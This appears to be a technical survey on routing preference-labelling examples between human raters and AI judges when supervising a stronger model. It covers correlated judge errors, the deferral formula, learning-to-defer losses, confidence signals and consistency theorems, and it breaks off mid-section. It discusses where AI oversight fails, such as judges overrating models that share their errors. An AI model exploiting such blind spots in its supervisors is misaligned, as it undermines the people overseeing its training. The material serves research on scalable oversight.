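# Choosing between human and AI judgment, example by example, to supervise a stronger model

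## The routing problem

In the later stages of training a large language model, developers use judgments of its answers. A judge compares two answers the model has written and marks the better one, and training then pushes the model toward answers of that kind. The judge used to be a person but is increasingly another language model. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists reward modelling, the filtering of synthetic data and post-training in general among the places where developers now rely on AI verdicts. Routing is a proposal for using both kinds of judge. For each example, software estimates whether a person or an AI is more likely to judge it correctly, and takes the label from that one.

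The supervised model is the model in training. Human raters, who range from crowd workers to specialists, label its outputs. An AI judge is a model that does the same labelling, and the router is the rule or model that chooses between the raters and the judge for each example. The supervised model may be better than both at many tasks, and then none of the three is sure to know the right answer. If the raters and the judge always knew better than the supervised model, routing would simply be a way to save money.

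### One comparison, start to finish

Suppose a user asks why the Moon always shows the same face to Earth. The supervised model writes two answers. Answer A is short and a little dry: the Moon turns on its axis once per orbit. Answer B is warm, longer and wrong, since it explains that the Moon does not turn at all. The router takes in the prompt and both answers, often together with a number for the AI judge's confidence, and sends the comparison either to the AI judge or to a human rater. Back comes a label, say "A is better". The developer pools it with many thousands of others and fits a reward model, which gives any answer a score $r$. The usual fit assumes that

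$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

so that each label pulls the two scores apart in its own direction. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the supervised model to write answers that score higher.

Apart from the router, this is the standard pipeline of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes four steps: people rank outputs, the developer aggregates the rankings if several people saw the same output, fits the reward model, and fine-tunes. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. When an AI judge does the ranking, the process is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A wrong label does much the same harm in every variant. If a rater wrongly prefers answer B because of its warm tone, the reward model learns to give warmth slightly too much weight,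 and applies that error to answers nobody labelled.

### The trouble with a single supervisor

Human raters are slow. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers check single sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot against the web, and each worker checked about 25 an hour. At that pace, 100,000 labels take 4,000 hours with one person per label. Individual workers matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six workers matched it 80.6% of the time. The AI judge in the study, a Gemini model with a search tool, matched it 87.7% of the time.

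Questions of value are less clear-cut. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing preference data, which reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Labels that depend this much on which raters are included are unreliable training data.

AI judges are cheap and fast, and on many tasks they are more accurate on average than human judges. But a judge often shares training data and methods with the model it judges, so it may miss the mistakes that model tends to make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance, and the overlap was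 larger between more accurate models. A model used as a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrates models weaker than itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a much bigger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%, on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

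Adding a second AI judge from another company seems to help less than one would hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three frontier judges from three providers. Each was 91–93% accurate, yet they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same pattern across two different kinds of judge, and only small gains from passing cases from one kind to the other. A human rater who is less accurate on average may therefore be more useful than another AI judge, if the human errs on different examples.

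### What routing can gain

On the examples that the router leaves with the AI judge, the labels are the same as they would have been with no router at all. Any change in accuracy has to come from the examples that go to humans. So

$$\Delta = s \times (h - m)$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in overall label accuracy compared with AI-only labelling, $s$ is the share of examples sent to humans, $h$ is human accuracy on that share, and $m$ is the AI judge's accuracy on the same share. The overall accuracy of human raters does not appear in the formula.

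Suppose the AI judge is right on 90% of all examples, and humans are right on 75% of any subset. If a router sends humans the 20% of examples on which the AI judge is right only 65% of the time, overall accuracy rises by 0.20 × (75 − 65), or 2 points, compared with using the AI judge alone. If the router picks the 20% at random, accuracy falls by 3 points, because the AI judge would have been right on 90% of those examples.

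| | Kept by the AI judge | Sent to humans | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 100% of examples, 90% right | none | 90% |
| Good router | 80% of examples, 96.25% right | 20% of examples, 75% right | 92% |
| Random router | 80% of examples, 90% right | 20% of examples, 75% right | 87% |

Both routers use the same humans, AI judge and budget, so the 5-point difference comes entirely from which examples they send to the humans. A router can do damage even if it chooses better than random. Suppose that 60% of the examples it sends come from the weak region, and that the AI judge is right on 90% of the rest. The AI judge's accuracy on everything sent is then 75%, the same as the humans', and the gain is zero. If the share from the weak region were any smaller, the developer would do better to drop the human raters and save the money. The formula also fits real data. In the fact-checking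 study by Jain and colleagues, humans judged 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI judge on them, which gives the 1.6-point improvement that the study measured.

In its strongest form, the argument implies that each example should go to the supervisor with the higher competence on it, meaning the higher probability of labeling it correctly. Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that trains a system to handle some cases itself and pass others to an expert. Its methods turn this rule into a loss function for training a router.

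### Averaging and assistance

One alternative to routing is to collect labels from both the person and the AI on every example and merge them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, did this with a Bayesian model of human and machine predictions. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, simplified it to a logistic regression that weighs each party's answer by its confidence. They tried the method on a test in which humans and models tell a real neuroscience abstract from one with altered results. The humans were less accurate than the models, but adding a human improved every team of models. The models were more similar to one another than to the humans in which items they found hard, so on this test, at least, the humans' errors fell on different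 items. Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were only modestly better than the humans, reasoning that a vastly superior teammate may leave the others nothing to add.

When the researchers in that experiment left out confidence, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one, although leaving it out made no difference in an image-recognition task. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) notes that if two judges give only yes-or-no labels, without confidence, and a coin flip settles disagreements, the combined accuracy equals the mean of their two accuracies. For the invented supervisors above, that is 82.5%, well below the AI judge alone. Averaging also requires a human to judge all 100,000 examples, which takes 4,000 hours. A router that sends 20% of them to the human cuts this to 800 hours.

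The other alternative is assistance: the human gives the label, but sees the AI's evidence, reasoning or verdict first. Results from human-AI work in general are discouraging when the AI is better than the human. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises an earlier meta-analysis by the same team, in which the combination typically did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better, and beat both where the human was better. This favours routing first and assisting afterwards, since a working router gives humans the examples they judge better than the AI does. Vaccaro and colleagues also found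 better results where people and AI divided the work, though a comparison across studies cannot show that the division was the cause.

### Confidence, calibration and coverage

A router cannot observe competence directly, so it has to estimate it. The simplest signal is the AI judge's own confidence. In the usual formal set-up, given in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), the judge maps a query and two responses to a preference, a second function assigns that preference a confidence score, and the developer accepts the preference if the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. Coverage is the share of examples on which the AI judge's label is accepted, or $1 - s$ in the notation above. Jain and colleagues ran their AI judge up to 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence. They sent the 280 of 1,918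 sentences with confidence of 0.62 or below to humans, so coverage was about 85%.

A confidence score is meaningful only if it is calibrated, which means it matches the judge's actual accuracy. A calibrated judge is right on 80% of the labels it gives at 80% confidence. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats calibration as a measurement problem separate from accuracy, and cites evidence that AI judges tend to be overconfident. If the AI judge in the invented example reports 90% confidence on the weak region, where it is right 65% of the time, it will keep labeling the examples that should go to humans.

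Calibration is not enough, however. A judge that reports 90% confidence on every example, and is right on 90% of them, is perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because its confidence does not separate hard examples from easy ones. A router that relies on this confidence alone can only pick at random, which gives 87% accuracy. The AI judge's confidence also doesn't measure human accuracy. If examples in the weak region are hard for humans too, human accuracy there might be 60% instead of 75%, and even the good router loses a point.

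### Correct in two senses

All of these formulas assume that a label is either correct or incorrect, which is partly true for the Moon question. Anyone can check whether the Moon rotates, but whether a warm answer is better than a dry one depends on what people want, so the human answer partly defines which label is correct.

Coyne distinguishes several roles, often unstated, that raters play in existing pipelines. Their judgments can be evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Raters can also hold a kind of authority, like a small representative assembly, so that their verdict gives developers a reason to act whether or not it matches some prior truth. Sometimes they only extend the developers' own preferences to new cases. OpenAI said openly that it was aligning InstructGPT to its researchers' preferences, and it screened out prospective raters who agreed with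 the researchers less than 75% of the time.

Jain and colleagues write that humans are "definitionally more accurate" on the slice of data that concerns human preferences. This seems true of humanity, or of a product's users, as a group, but not of the one rater who happens to get the example. Suppose 70% of users prefer a warm tone and the developer wants labels that match the majority. A randomly chosen rater gives the majority's answer 70% of the time. An AI judge that has learned the majority's taste gives it every time, so a router that sends all matters of taste to single raters makes the labels worse. Someone still has to ask people to find out whether the AI judge has learned their taste correctly. This comparison does not apply when the raters have the authority to decide the question, as an assembly does, because even a very good AI prediction of the assembly's vote does not have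 the standing of a vote.

This matters for routers because estimating competence requires something to check labels against. Coyne argues that reference labels and rates of agreement between raters make sense when the target is a fact, but not when raters represent a population's varied preferences or exercise authority over the outcome. A router fitted to human "errors" on questions of taste may only be learning which raters hold minority views. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and handling each in the way that suits it. For the Moon question, that would mean one label for accuracy and another for tone.

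### When the supervised model is the strongest party

Even on plain matters of fact, no router can produce a correct label where both supervisors are wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed one minus the probability of a joint error. If the AI judge is right on 90% of examples, humans are right on 75%, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 2.5% of examples, and routing can reach at most 97.5% accuracy. If humans are also wrong on every example the AI judge gets wrong, the maximum is 90% and routing gains nothing. A stronger supervised model probably lowers the maximum, since more of its outputs will concern questions that neither supervisor can settle. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. In training, this bias would penalize the supervised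 model for correct answers on questions where it has surpassed its judge.

Reference answers also become unavailable. Both $h$ and $m$ are accuracies against a reference, and a developer without one cannot tell a good router from a random one by looking at the labels they produce. Jain and colleagues used the majority vote of three specially trained raters as their reference. They worked on single sentences because good reference labels were easier to collect for sentences than for whole responses. They expect such labels to become harder to get as AI catches up with experts.

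Some tasks already have no answer key except experts' own opinions. In *TASTE*, for example, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% at first. It rose to 68% after they had discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the preferences held with strong confidence. A further filter for clear differences in score left 92 pairs of proposals, on which estimated human agreement was 77% and the best AI model scored 60%. These last two figures measure agreement with other humans, on pairs selected because humans were likely to agree about them, so they don't justify sending every comparison to humans. They don't show how competent humans or the model are on the contested pairs that the filter removed, and a router in a real pipeline would have to choose a supervisor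 for those as well.

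## How routers are built

Routing by competence grew out of earlier work on when a classifier should decline to answer. Chow studied this "reject option" in papers from 1957 and 1970. Each refusal carries a fixed penalty $c$, and each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. As Mozannar and Sontag (2020) recount in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the best policy is to answer only when the classifier's confidence is at least $1 - c$. If the penalty for refusing is 0.1, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

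A fixed penalty for refusing a case ignores what happens to that case next. In a labelling pipeline, somebody has to label the refused cases, and that person is better at some than at others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) therefore replaces the fixed penalty with the actual loss of the person who decides next, and calls this learning to defer. Its example is a skin-cancer model that does badly on melanomas without pigment. A reject option passes those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the model should answer even when its confidence is low. The paper also proves that learning to defer is equivalent to learning to reject, the fixed-penalty version, when the human has the same loss on every example. The literature has grown quickly since then. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) selected 37 papers on learning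 to reject and 63 on learning to defer.

### The deferral loss and the best rule

Let $x$ stand for everything the router takes in. Let $y$ be the correct label, and $\hat y_{AI}$ and $\hat y_H$ the labels from the AI judge and the human. The router's decision $d(x)$ is 0 if it keeps the AI label and 1 if it defers to the human. Mozannar and Sontag count an error whenever the chosen supervisor is wrong:

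$$L(d) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_{AI} \neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{d(x)=0\} + \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_H \neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{d(x)=1\}\big]$$

Each indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so $L$ is simply the error rate of the finished dataset.

To find the best rule, take one $x$ at a time. Write $p_{AI}(x)$ and $p_H(x)$ for the competences of the AI judge and the human on this $x$. Keeping the AI label then has an expected loss of $1 - p_{AI}(x)$, and deferring has an expected loss of $1 - p_H(x)$. The decision at one $x$ doesn't affect the loss at any other, so the router minimises the total by taking the smaller loss everywhere:

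$$d^*(x) = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad p_H(x) \geq p_{AI}(x)$$

No router can do better than this rule with the same $x$ and the same two supervisors. In the invented example, the rule sends the weak region to humans, who are right 75% of the time there, while the AI judge is right 65% of the time.

Both competences depend on what $x$ contains. If $x$ is empty, they equal the overall accuracies of 75% and 90%, and the best rule is never to defer. The human may know things that $x$ leaves out, such as the result of a web search. The router doesn't need that information, because it only has to predict when having it helps.

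The developer doesn't know $p_{AI}$ and $p_H$ in advance. The designs below differ mainly in how they estimate these two numbers or avoid needing them.

### A threshold on the AI judge's confidence

*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls confidence-based review the dominant strategy for combining human and AI annotation. The router uses only the AI judge's confidence and accepts the AI label when that confidence is above a threshold, as in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to two AI models. A reward model passes the cases it is uncertain about to an AI judge that takes more compute to run.

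Setting the threshold can be very easy. The usual method, described in the survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), is to run the model on held-out examples, sort the confidence scores and use a percentile as the threshold. If the budget allows 20% of examples to go to humans, the threshold is the 20th percentile. This method requires no correct labels, but a developer who wants a particular error rate needs them to measure how accurate the judge is above each candidate threshold.

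*ACT as Human* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, a budget for human labels of one minus the AI annotator's accuracy, plus a buffer. Without the buffer, the budget would be just large enough if the router found every error and nothing else, but in practice it misses some. On six datasets, models trained on the resulting labels did somewhat worse than they should have, and an extra 10% of human labels nearly closed the gap on four.

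The design is weak because it ignores $p_H$. Suppose the AI judge's confidence is 0.65 on two comparisons, and humans would be right 75% of the time on the first and 55% on the second. A threshold sends both or neither to humans, while the best rule sends only the first. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, note that simple score-based rules can fail when the experts are specialised or the data shift. Sending humans only low-confidence cases also misses errors made with high confidence. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate-speech classifiers trained on human labels with ones trained on AI labels. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2–14% of their errors at over 90% confidence, compared with 11–30% or 21–39% for those trained on AI labels, depending on which AI did the labelling.

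### Predicting whether each supervisor is right

A more direct design estimates how likely the AI and the human each are to be right. The developer collects a fitting set in which each example has a correct label, an AI label and a human label. One classifier learns to predict from $x$ whether the AI judge is right, and another learns the same for the human. On a new example, the router computes both probabilities and picks the supervisor with the higher one. Mozannar and Sontag trace this method to work by Raghu and colleagues in 2019.

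In this design, "the human" is usually a pool of raters rather than one person. Madras and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because decision-makers share tendencies, and a model fitted on some of them could generalize to others. But $p_H(x)$ is then the competence of a typical rater, and the rater who gets the example may be much better or worse.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) uses logistic regression or a random forest for each supervisor. It illustrates the gain from routing with two small language models on multiple-choice questions. Cohere Small gets 32% right overall and LLaMa-13B gets 47%, but Cohere Small does better on college chemistry. A router that used only the overall scores would send every question to LLaMa-13B, including the chemistry ones.

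Their router also learns as it works. After each task, it updates its estimate for the supervisor it chose, based on whether the answer was correct. This suits tasks like radiology, where the correct answer may become known later. Preference data for a strong supervised model rarely come with a correct answer, so the developer would have to get one for each example from a more reliable source.

### Training the predictor and the router together

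If the developer can also train the AI judge, they can improve results further. A judge with limited capacity should specialise in the examples that humans get wrong, but training it on its own does not steer it towards those examples.

Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example in which the data contain a majority group and a minority group, and the expert classifies the majority perfectly. The model can only separate classes with a straight line. Trained alone to reduce average error over both groups, it fails to separate the classes in either. Trained jointly with the router, it no longer has to fit the majority, so it learns a good line for the minority, and the router learns another line between the groups. Adding two separate predictors of correctness can't fix the model that was trained alone, because it already performs badly on both groups.

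The joint design takes in $x$ and returns either a label or "defer". Mozannar and Sontag build it by adding one output to an ordinary classifier, so a judge that chooses between answers A and B has three outputs: A, B and defer. Each training example consists of an input, its correct label and the expert's label. Where the expert was wrong, the training objective rewards only the correct label. Where the expert was right, it rewards both the correct label and deferring, and a tunable weight lets the developer shift training toward examples the expert gets wrong. The objective is a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error count above.

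### A router around a fixed AI judge

In most alignment pipelines, the AI judge is a large language model that the developer either accesses through an interface or does not want to retrain for each labelling project. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) gives the same reason for studying a two-stage version of the problem: retraining the predictor is often too expensive or slow. The predictor is trained in the first stage and stays fixed in the second, when the developer trains only the router. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes the predictor in this setup as one more expert. This design suits a fixed AI judge best, and joint training has no advantage when the judge cannot change.

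The loss then becomes a choice between two supervisors, each with a cost:

$$C_{AI} = \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_{AI} \neq y\}, \qquad C_H = \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_H \neq y\} + q$$

where $q$ is the price of a human label, in units of one wrong label. The router pays $C_{AI}$ if it keeps the AI label and $C_H$ if it defers. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, train such a router with a cost-sensitive logistic loss. If $g(x)$ is the router's score in favour of the human, the loss on one example is

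$$C_{AI}\,\log(1 + e^{-g(x)}) + C_H\,\log(1 + e^{g(x)})$$

In training, an AI error pushes the router's score $g(x)$ up and a human error pushes it down. The router defers to the human when $g(x)$ is positive. For a given $x$, the loss is smallest at $g(x) = \log(\bar C_{AI}/\bar C_H)$, where the bars denote average costs. In the weak region with free human labels, this is $\log(0.35/0.25)$, or about 0.34, so the router correctly defers.

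The problem is even simpler for comparisons between two answers. If the AI judge and the human give the same label, they are either both right or both wrong, so the router's choice doesn't affect the error count. If human labels are free, the router can therefore be an ordinary classifier trained on disagreements to predict who was right, and the developer needs correct labels only for those examples. However, there may be few useful examples to learn from. If a 90% accurate AI judge and 75% accurate humans label 5,000 fitting examples with independent errors, they disagree on about 1,500, and the human is right on only about 375 of those. The router has to learn when to defer to the human by contrasting those 375 with the other 1,125. Collecting human labels for all 5,000 examples takes 200 hours at 25 labels an hour.

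The single score is cheaper to fit than two separate predictors of correctness, which need correct labels for all 5,000 examples. But the separate predictors provide two probabilities that the developer can reuse when the price of human time changes.

### Several supervisors, and information for them

A pipeline may have several kinds of human rater and more than one AI judge. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give each expert $j$ a cost of the form

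$$C_j = \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_j \neq y\} + \beta_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ weighs that expert's errors and $\beta_j$ is a fixed fee. The router has one score per expert and returns the name of the expert with the highest. The best rule is again to pick the lowest expected cost. Suppose that all errors weigh 1, an AI label is free, a crowd worker costs 0.01 and a specialist costs 0.10. The invented accuracies below then give a different choice for each kind of comparison:

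| Comparison turns on | AI judge | Crowd worker | Specialist | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 97% right, cost 0.03 | 85% right, cost 0.16 | 95% right, cost 0.15 | AI judge |
| Noticing the user's sarcasm | 70% right, cost 0.30 | 88% right, cost 0.13 | 88% right, cost 0.22 | Crowd worker |
| Orbital mechanics | 65% right, cost 0.35 | 55% right, cost 0.46 | 92% right, cost 0.18 | Specialist |

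Fitting such a router is expensive because the standard methods need every expert's label on every training example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* reduces the cost by querying only some of the experts on each example. Other methods don't assign each example to a single supervisor. *JABER* (2026) describes QUORUM, which divides a fixed budget between human and AI annotators and may collect several judgments of the same item. JABER itself starts from an existing label and chooses which check to run on it next.

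*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the router to choose both an expert and a source of advice for that expert, such as retrieved passages, before seeing the advice. The router is trained to minimize the sum of the expected error, the expert's fee and the source's fee, and it can always choose no advice. Adding advice can reverse the ranking of supervisors. Suppose an AI judge is right 80% of the time alone and 83% with passages, while a human is right 75% alone and 92% with them. If the fees are 0.02 for the human, 0.04 for the passages and zero for the AI judge, the AI judge is the best choice without advice, with a total of 0.20, but the human with passages has a lower total of 0.14.

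Montreuil and colleagues show that a router can choose wrongly if it is trained in the obvious way, with one score for the expert, another for the source of advice, and the two losses multiplied. In their example, one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the other has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is to use the first expert and skip the advice. With exponential losses, the router picks the second expert, because the first expert's high penalty with advice counts against it even though the router could avoid that penalty by not getting advice.

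Their own method uses one unaided expert, whose result is known on every training record, as a reference. It learns how often each other option fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If an option fails 10% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the option's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. This helps when training records contain only some of the advice sources, because the router can still learn about the reference from every record. In a labelling pipeline, the AI judge would be a natural reference because its labels are the cheapest to collect. On a fact-checking dataset and a dataset where the router buys sensitive features, the method had the lowest average loss at every fee tested, provided that the training records contained all the sources.

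### Where the confidence score comes from

A confidence score can be the only input to a threshold router or one of many features in the other designs. For an ordinary classifier, it is the probability of the top class. For a language model that reasons before giving a verdict, the nearest equivalent is the probability of the word that states the verdict, but this often doesn't work. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that many commercial models do not provide these probabilities. Where they were available, over 99% of them exceeded 0.999 when the judge wrote its verdict in a structured format, so they could not separate good verdicts from bad ones.

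**Stated confidence** is the substitute that takes the least compute. The developer prompts the judge for a number from 0 to 100 along with its verdict, then divides the number by 100. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) adds a correction step, in which a function fitted on held-out labelled data maps each stated number to the observed accuracy. The raw numbers can be badly off. For *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered multiple-choice legal questions, some of which had no correct option. When no option was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Rejecting every answer with confidence below 0.90 removed many of the wrong picks, but finding that threshold required labelled data. A judge may well also pick confidently when both of the supervised model's answers are wrong.

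**Agreement among repeated samples**, which Jain and colleagues used, is the share of runs that return the majority verdict. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found that ten runs worked best, which costs about ten times as much as a single run.

The comparison used expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when verdicts are grouped into bins by confidence and each bin is weighted by its size. On human preference data, agreement had an error of 0.065 for a Qwen judge, against 0.194 for stated confidence. For a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, stated confidence did better, with an error of 0.121 against 0.223 for agreement, so neither signal is safe to adopt without testing it on the particular judge.

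**Entropy over clusters of equivalent answers**, or semantic entropy, extends agreement to free text. Qi and colleagues trace it to a 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues. The developer samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and computes

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of samples in cluster $k$. (The original version can also weight samples by their probability.) Suppose the judge explains ten times why the Moon always shows the same face. Six explanations say in various words that it turns once per orbit, three say that it does not turn, and one blames the Earth's shadow. The entropy is 0.90. If all ten agreed in meaning it would be 0, and if a program compared the exact wording and found ten different texts it would be 2.30, which would greatly overstate the judge's uncertainty. For a bare choice between A and B there are only two clusters, so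 entropy ranks examples exactly as agreement does. It adds something only where the judge writes out an answer or a critique.

Two newer signals avoid repeated runs. Radharapu and colleagues train a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is correct. On the preference data above, the probe's calibration error was 0.077 for the Qwen judge and 0.047 for the Llama judge. The probe requires access to the judge's internals. Its estimates are also conservative, and on an easier test set they were worse calibrated than stated confidence for all eight judges.

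VERDI instead checks the judge's written reasoning for steps that contradict the verdict, for split evidence and for quotations that do not appear in the source. In one test by Qi and colleagues at the job site Indeed, the judge was GPT-5.4-mini, which checked details of job postings with 83.7% accuracy. Flagging 22.9% of its verdicts caught 87.7% of its errors, so about three in five flagged verdicts were wrong, leaving humans a lot of room to improve on them. The signal was weaker on questions of style, where the reasoning contains fewer checkable steps.

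### Putting a price on human time

With a price $q$ on each human label, the best rule becomes to defer only when

$$p_H(x) - p_{AI}(x) \geq q$$

Soen and colleagues state that, for any fixed model and any loss, a router should defer to a human when doing so is expected to reduce the loss by at least the penalty for deferring. With a higher penalty, humans see only the examples on which their advantage over the model is large.

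To see the effect, split the weak region of the invented example in two. Out of 100,000 comparisons:

| Group | Comparisons | AI judge right | Humans right | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 5,000 | 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| Hard | 15,000 | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| The rest | 80,000 | 96.25% | 75% | −21.25 points |

With no penalty for using human labels, the router sends both the hardest and the hard groups to humans, which takes 20,000 labels and gives 92% accuracy. At a penalty of 0.10 per label, it sends only the hardest group, which lowers accuracy to 91.25% and cuts human time from 800 hours to 200. At 0.30, it sends nothing and accuracy is 90%. Labeling only the hardest group gives most of the accuracy gain for a quarter of the human work, provided the router can tell the two groups apart.

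The price $q$ is easier to set in money. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 530 human labels cost $44 (roughly 8 cents each) and about 25,000 AI labels cost $29 (roughly a tenth of a cent each). A developer who would pay $1 to avoid one wrong label should set $q$ at about 0.08. In the hardest group, avoiding one error takes four human labels and costs about 33 cents. In the hard group, avoiding one takes twenty labels and costs about $1.66, so the developer should leave that group to the AI judge. With specialists at $5 per label, avoiding an error would cost $20 even in the hardest group.

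Often the limit is a fixed number of rater hours rather than a price. Wu and colleagues show that a limit on hours is equivalent to a price. The best policy under a capacity limit subtracts a constant, which economists call a shadow price, from each supervisor's expected accuracy and picks the supervisor with the highest result. With two supervisors, this means ranking all examples by human advantage and sending humans the top of the list until their hours run out. When examples arrive one at a time, the router tracks how far each supervisor is ahead of its quota and lowers that supervisor's score accordingly.

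In their set-up, the router must meet the quota, as when a hospital decides that doctors will handle 10% of cases. Too large a quota can lower accuracy. Suppose a developer with a standing team of raters requires them to label 40% of the comparisons in the table. The router would have to send them 20,000 examples from the group where the AI judge is far better, and overall accuracy would drop to 87.75%, below that of the AI judge alone. For training data, it is safer to treat human capacity as an upper limit and let some of it go unused.

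## What the consistency theorems guarantee

A developer would like to train the router directly on the error count $L(d)$ from the previous section, but this rarely works because neural networks learn by following slopes, and this function is flat almost everywhere. Suppose a router defers whenever a score exceeds some threshold, and the developer moves the threshold slightly. Usually no example crosses it, so the count stays the same and the developer can't tell which direction is better. When an example does cross, the count jumps.

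Better search methods don't solve the problem in general. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied a simple version of joint training, in which the classifier and the router each split the data with one straight boundary. They proved that even when some such pair makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin flip. The proof assumes that the complexity classes NP and RP differ, as most theorists believe. Without deferral, finding a perfect straight boundary can be done efficiently whenever one exists. The paper also gives an exact method, but it needs two yes-or-no variables per training example and is practical only for moderately sized problems.

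Developers therefore train on a smooth surrogate loss instead. The consistency theorems describe when minimising the surrogate also minimises the errors.

### Deferral as an extra class

The surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag uses the three outputs described earlier, with scores $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the two answers and $g_\perp$ for deferring. A softmax function turns them into positive shares that add up to 1:

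$$\sigma_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{e^{g_A} + e^{g_B} + e^{g_\perp}}$$

The model chooses the option with the largest share. On a training example with correct label $y$ and human label $\hat y_H$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_H = y\}\,\log \sigma_\perp$$

The second term, which rewards deferring, only appears if the human was right.

To see where this leads, fix one input $x$ and average over the labels that could come with it. Let $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ be the probabilities that A and B are correct, and $p_H$ the human's competence, all given $x$. The average loss is

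$$-\eta_A \log \sigma_A - \eta_B \log \sigma_B - p_H \log \sigma_\perp$$

At the minimum, moving a sliver of share from one option to another cannot help. A sliver added to option $i$ lowers the loss in proportion to its weight divided by its current share, so this ratio must be the same for all three options. The shares are then proportional to the weights, which add up to $1 + p_H$:

$$\sigma_A = \frac{\eta_A}{1+p_H}, \qquad \sigma_B = \frac{\eta_B}{1+p_H}, \qquad \sigma_\perp = \frac{p_H}{1+p_H}$$

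Suppose A is correct with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.3, and the human is right with probability 0.8. Dividing each by their sum, 1.8, gives shares of 0.39 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.44 for deferring. Deferring has the largest share, so the system defers. This is the right choice because the human errs 20% of the time and the best possible model errs 30%. If the human is right only 60% of the time, the shares become 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model answers A itself. Dividing by a common number never changes which option is largest, so the minimiser always makes the same choice as the best rule.

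The surrogate loss is also convex in the scores and never smaller than the error count. Developers often tune the weight that shifts training towards examples the human gets wrong, but Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that the loss is consistent only when that weight is 1.

### Estimates of accuracy above 1

The best rule only needs to know which supervisor is more likely to be right. Once human labels have a price, the router also needs to know by how much. In the formulas above, the human's competence can be recovered from the deferral share:

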